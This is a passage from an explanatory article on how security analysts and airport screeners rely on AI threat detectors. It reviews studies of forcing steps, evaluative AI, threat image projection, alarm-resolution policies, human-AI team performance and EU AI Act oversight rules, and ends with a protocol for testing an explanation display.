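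A 30-second wait on each of 500 alerts would take analysts more than four hours. Forcing is therefore easier to justify for a small group of alerts, such as those on critical servers that the AI recommends closing. Forcing also doesn't give analysts new evidence. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, people who made their own estimate before seeing the AI's were no better at telling when the AI was right.

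### Evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed a larger change, which he called "evaluative AI". The tool helps rule out unlikely possibilities, and the person then asks for evidence for and against the remaining ones. The tool doesn't have to recommend an answer. For the login alert, an analyst could compare the evidence that an attacker stole the password with the evidence that jsmith is travelling.

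In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), Le and colleagues tested this with 302 online participants who judged whether houses had low, medium or high prices. When the model was wrong, participants who saw evidence for and against each price but no recommendation gave the same answer as the model in 53% of cases, compared with 74% for those who saw a recommendation. But the participants without a recommendation also disagreed with the model more often when it was right (24% of cases, compared with 18%). They took no longer to decide, and their stated probabilities were slightly more accurate.

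The model was wrong on half of the houses, so any display that made people follow it less had an advantage. Evaluative AI reduces errors only when the model is wrong on more than about 24% of cases, assuming that accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one count equally as errors, and that people behave the same way with a better model. Evidence can also mislead people when the model makes no recommendation. For one expensive house, all the evidence shown for "medium" was positive, and every participant who saw it in a follow-up experiment chose "medium". Similarly, if an attacker logs in with a stolen password during office hours, all the evidence shown for "harmless" could be positive.

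Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people open evidence for and against. He asked 375 online participants to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. The group that could open the evidence had the worst average score, although the differences between groups were not significant. They took about 52 seconds per case, versus 41 for people who saw only a recommendation, and more than a third did not open the evidence every time. With four cases per person, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

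*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 online participants judged whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. It measured how much evidence they required before saying yes. Accuracy and sensitivity (d') did not differ significantly between displays, but recommendations made participants more willing to say yes, lowering the decision threshold c by 0.19 to 0.34. When participants saw evidence without a recommendation, c was about the same as without AI, but they took 49 seconds per case, compared with 29 seconds when they saw only a recommendation.

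The shift that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias could be an improvement in threat detection. Their baseline c was 1.16, which indicates a strong reluctance to report a signal. For a person with a d' of 1, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the hit rate from about 25% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%. A SOC that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm would often want that change, but it should choose the threshold deliberately rather than let the display shift it as a side effect.

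### Pointing analysts to the relevant context

A tool can also help the analyst choose which evidence to examine and leave the verdict to them. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from earlier investigations which groups of data, such as packet counts or payload information, are worth checking for a given alert. The researchers had no records from real analysts, so they trained the assistant on the choices of simulated ones.

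In the user study, 13 people classified four network alerts in each of three conditions. Twelve of them had never used an intrusion detection system. The participants saw SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack but no recommended answer.

| | All data | Only the data the assistant chose | Assistant's choice, which users could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
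| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |

The assistant's selection of data raised the number of correct answers from 34 to 45 out of 52. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers were for harmless traffic that was easy to mistake for an attack. Seven of the 13 people classified this traffic correctly with the selection, while nobody did with all the data. The gain is promising but could depend heavily on which alerts the researchers picked.

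The condition in which users could change the selection always came last, so tiredness may explain part of its poor result. Some participants were also confused when the full data and the selected data pointed to different answers. An experienced analyst might resolve such a conflict, and would be harmed more by a tool that hid the deciding fact. The assistant selected only from measurements of network traffic, so it could not supply the local knowledge that analysts often need.

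### Training and feedback

Teaching people how a detector works might help them recognise its mistakes. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about an AI that detects prohibited items, then asked them to explain X-ray images on which the AI had made right or wrong suggestions.

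The screeners given detailed information scored higher on a knowledge test but did not explain the AI's behaviour better or trust it more. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit, and it did not measure whether screeners followed the AI appropriately. Staufer and colleagues suggest discussing examples of the AI's decisions and letting screeners practise with it. This would show them cases where the AI fails, which a description of the technology may not do.

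In three experiments set in a medical context, warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). But in the city-photo experiment, people who learned that an AI's confidence scores were inflated rejected more of its good advice as well. A warning works better if it names the kinds of cases the AI gets wrong.

Feedback on missed threats usually has to come from threat image projection, which inserts stored threat images into scans of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it had inserted an image. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without that image. If the screener clears a bag with an inserted image, the system records a miss.

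Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many events it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. On average, 125 events gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as extra training, need at least 0.8, which took 214 events.

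The scores also predicted performance against real objects. In about 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose hit rate on inserted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than of the inserted images, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

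The airport's machines had no automated explosives detection, so the data show nothing about reliance on AI. An airport that has a detector could record whether it marked each inserted threat and then measure how often screeners find the ones it misses. It would have far fewer events to work with. Buser and colleagues confirmed that a standard formula describes how reliability changes when the number of events is multiplied by k:

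new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A screener at the airport saw about 345 inserted threats every six months. A detector that caught 86% of them would miss about 48. If reliability is r = 0.7 at 125 events, then k = 48 ÷ 125 and reliability at 48 events is about 0.47. This assumes that screeners differ as much on the images the detector misses as on other images. Results on the missed images could show whether a whole team overlooks them too, but would be a poor basis for judging individuals.

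Screeners also come to recognise stored images, so airports have to replace them. The average hit rate rose over the four years, and by the last six months it took 189 events to reach a reliability of 0.7. The system did not provide usable false-alarm data, so a screener could have raised their score by pressing the button more often. SOCs could insert recorded attacks into the alert queue in a similar way, provided they withdrew each one before anyone shut down a real system.

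### Sending alarmed bags straight to search

Organisations can also take the decision away from the person likely to get it wrong. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2019) describes two ways of handling alarms from explosives detectors. In some countries, screeners look at the marked area and can clear the bag (on-screen alarm resolution). In others, every bag with an alarm goes to a further search.

In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches with screening without a detector, using screeners at two international airports. Sending every bag that triggered an alarm to search gave the best detection. It also sent slightly more harmless bags to search, an increase the researchers considered acceptable in practice. When screeners resolved alarms on screen, those with less than a year's experience benefited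 substantially from the detector on both complete bombs and bare explosives, while experienced screeners benefited only on bare explosives.

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) shows why screeners miss so many threats when they resolve alarms on screen. The study analysed the decisions of 98 working screeners on X-ray images, some with a bomb hidden in an electronic device. The detector caught 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 9% of the other images. The last two rows of the table follow from the earlier ones.

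| | Devices screened separately | Devices left in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners followed | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms that screeners followed | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs without an alarm that screeners found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found, with on-screen resolution | about 54% | 39% |
| All bombs sent to search, if every alarm led to one | 85% | about 80% |

Screeners ignored many of the detector's true alarms and missed most of the bombs that it missed, so they under-relied and over-relied on it in the same session. Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every bag that sets off an alarm, but they did not test that policy. The last row assumes that screeners would look just as carefully at the remaining bags.

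Searching every bag the detector flags would mean more work for screeners. Out of 1,000 harmless bags, the detector would flag about 90, and screeners would otherwise have cleared roughly 80 of those. At three minutes each, the extra searches would take about four hours. The policy is still easy to defend. Suppose one bag in a million contained a bomb and passengers left electronic devices in their bags. For every bomb that screeners let through despite an alarm, they would also spare about 200,000 harmless bags a search. That would save some 10,000 hours of work, but a destroyed aircraft would cost far more.

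A search can also find a knife elsewhere in the bag that a screener may overlook after checking a misplaced mark. Airports that keep on-screen resolution can at least give screeners clear instructions. Hügli and colleagues advise instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are correct, and CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025) recommends them for inspecting images where the detector may have marked the wrong place.

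A SOC can copy this approach when the automatic step takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as collecting more logs or asking an employee to confirm a login. Automatically disconnecting a server after every alarm could do more damage than many attacks.

### People and AI against the better of the two

The airport results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. It measured the gap using Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

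| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird photos correctly alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, their accuracy rose from 55% alone to 69% with the AI, which was still lower than the AI's accuracy by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

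The average covers very different tasks, so it is weak evidence about any one tool. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

A later analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and its October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). This loss was smaller when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, perhaps only because people followed a superior AI more often. These associations are exploratory, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers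 at each stage of the automated process.

### Whether to keep a person in the decision

If an AI makes a decision better than people do, a person who can overrule it may only add errors. That is the main argument for removing the person, and the bomb experiment supports it. Keeping a human veto can also mislead managers, who may count it as a safeguard even when it blocks more correct alarms than it should.

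The argument depends on the AI being better on the cases that matter. A detector's average accuracy is measured on past cases, and attackers look for methods it has not learned to recognise. People may also make different mistakes from the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI systems outperformed either alone because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. Those groups combined several independent judgements, though, and an analyst who reads the AI's verdict first is not judging independently.

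People can also have information or duties that the AI lacks. Analysts at the university SOC knew that students used a remote-access tool that the assistant flagged as suspicious. At a checkpoint, an explosives detector doesn't detect knives. At Kenwood High School, human reviewers correctly cancelled the gun alert.

Organisations therefore have the most reason to keep a person involved where that person has separate evidence or where acting on a false alarm could seriously harm someone, and the least where the person sees only what the AI has already analysed and a further check takes little effort. In intermediate cases, an organisation can let people add alarms but not cancel them. Screeners would keep searching for weapons and for bombs the detector missed, but could not clear a bag it had flagged. This keeps the human contribution that the evidence supports, but requires more searches.

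### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output. This clause sets no limit on how many wrong outputs they may accept, so a provider could comply without showing that people catch the system's errors.

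For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not directly apply to much of the threat detection in SOCs and at airports. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes remote biometric identification, some police uses, border authorities' assessments of the security risk a traveller poses, and safety components of critical infrastructure. The Act's introductory text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity from the infrastructure category, so an ordinary SOC detector would not usually count as high-risk. EU aviation security law covers airport screening equipment. The AI Act requires the Commission to take Article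 14 and related requirements into account when it writes rules for AI in that equipment, but does not apply them directly.

Article 14 was due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that postpone this to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws is 2 August 2028.

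### Testing a display before deployment

An organisation can test how a display affects its own analysts before installing it. The following protocol is for a SOC deciding whether to add explanations to an AI's verdicts.

1. Decide what each error costs and what result would rule the display out. Here a miss costs 50 times as much as a needless escalation.
2. Collect 120 resolved cases with the AI's real outputs, 30 of each kind: threats it flagged, threats it called harmless, harmless cases it flagged, and harmless cases it called harmless. Don't create errors by reversing correct verdicts, because the explanations would still support the original ones.
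3. Recruit 24 of the analysts who would use the display. Give them their normal tools, realistic time limits and some practice with feedback.
4. Have each analyst judge 40 cases without AI, 40 with the verdict alone and 40 with the verdict and explanation, with ten of each kind in every set. Rotate the sets and their order so that each case appears equally often in each condition.
5. Don't ask for a judgement before showing the verdict, since that is itself a forcing step. RAIR and RSR need one, so measure them in a separate session.
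6. Record each decision, the time it took and whether the analyst opened the logs. Count errors separately for each kind of case.

Suppose the test gives these error rates.

| Kind of case | Error | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, AI right | Closed | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Threat, AI wrong | Closed | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Harmless, AI wrong | Escalated | 15% | 40% | 25% |
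| Harmless, AI right | Escalated | 5% | 3% | 2% |

The explanation reduces three kinds of error but makes analysts much more likely to close a real attack that the AI has missed. Each percentage comes from 240 decisions, which gives the 20-point increase a margin of error of about 9 points, or more because the same analysts and cases appear in more than one decision.

The test contains far more threats and AI errors than normal work, so the SOC has to reweight the results. The table assumes that 100 of every 10,000 cases are threats and that the AI flags 5% of the harmless ones. It gives a weighted total of errors, counting a needless escalation as 1. "AI alone" means escalating whatever the AI flags and closing everything else.

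| | AI catches 90% of threats | AI catches 50% of threats |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2,095 | 2,295 |
| Verdict only | 1,405 | 2,105 |
| Verdict and explanation | 1,112 | 2,312 |
| AI alone | 995 | 2,995 |

Adding an explanation to the AI's verdict lowers the total cost as long as the AI misses no more than about a third of threats. When the AI is working normally, the explanation helps, but the AI alone would do slightly better. If a new kind of attack cut the AI's detection rate to 50%, the explanation would do more harm than good, and the AI alone would be the worst choice. A SOC that expects attackers to adapt might leave out explanations, or show them only for alerts and not for "harmless" verdicts.

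A checkpoint could use the same design, adding images where the detector marks the wrong place and images of threats it was not built to find. In either setting, people may behave differently when threats are rare and false alarms have accumulated for weeks. The last stage is therefore a live trial with a few known cases hidden in the normal workload, including some that the AI gets wrong. Half of the staff would use the new display and half the old one. A supervisor would check every real case on which the AI and the analyst disagreed, plus a random sample of those they both dismissed.
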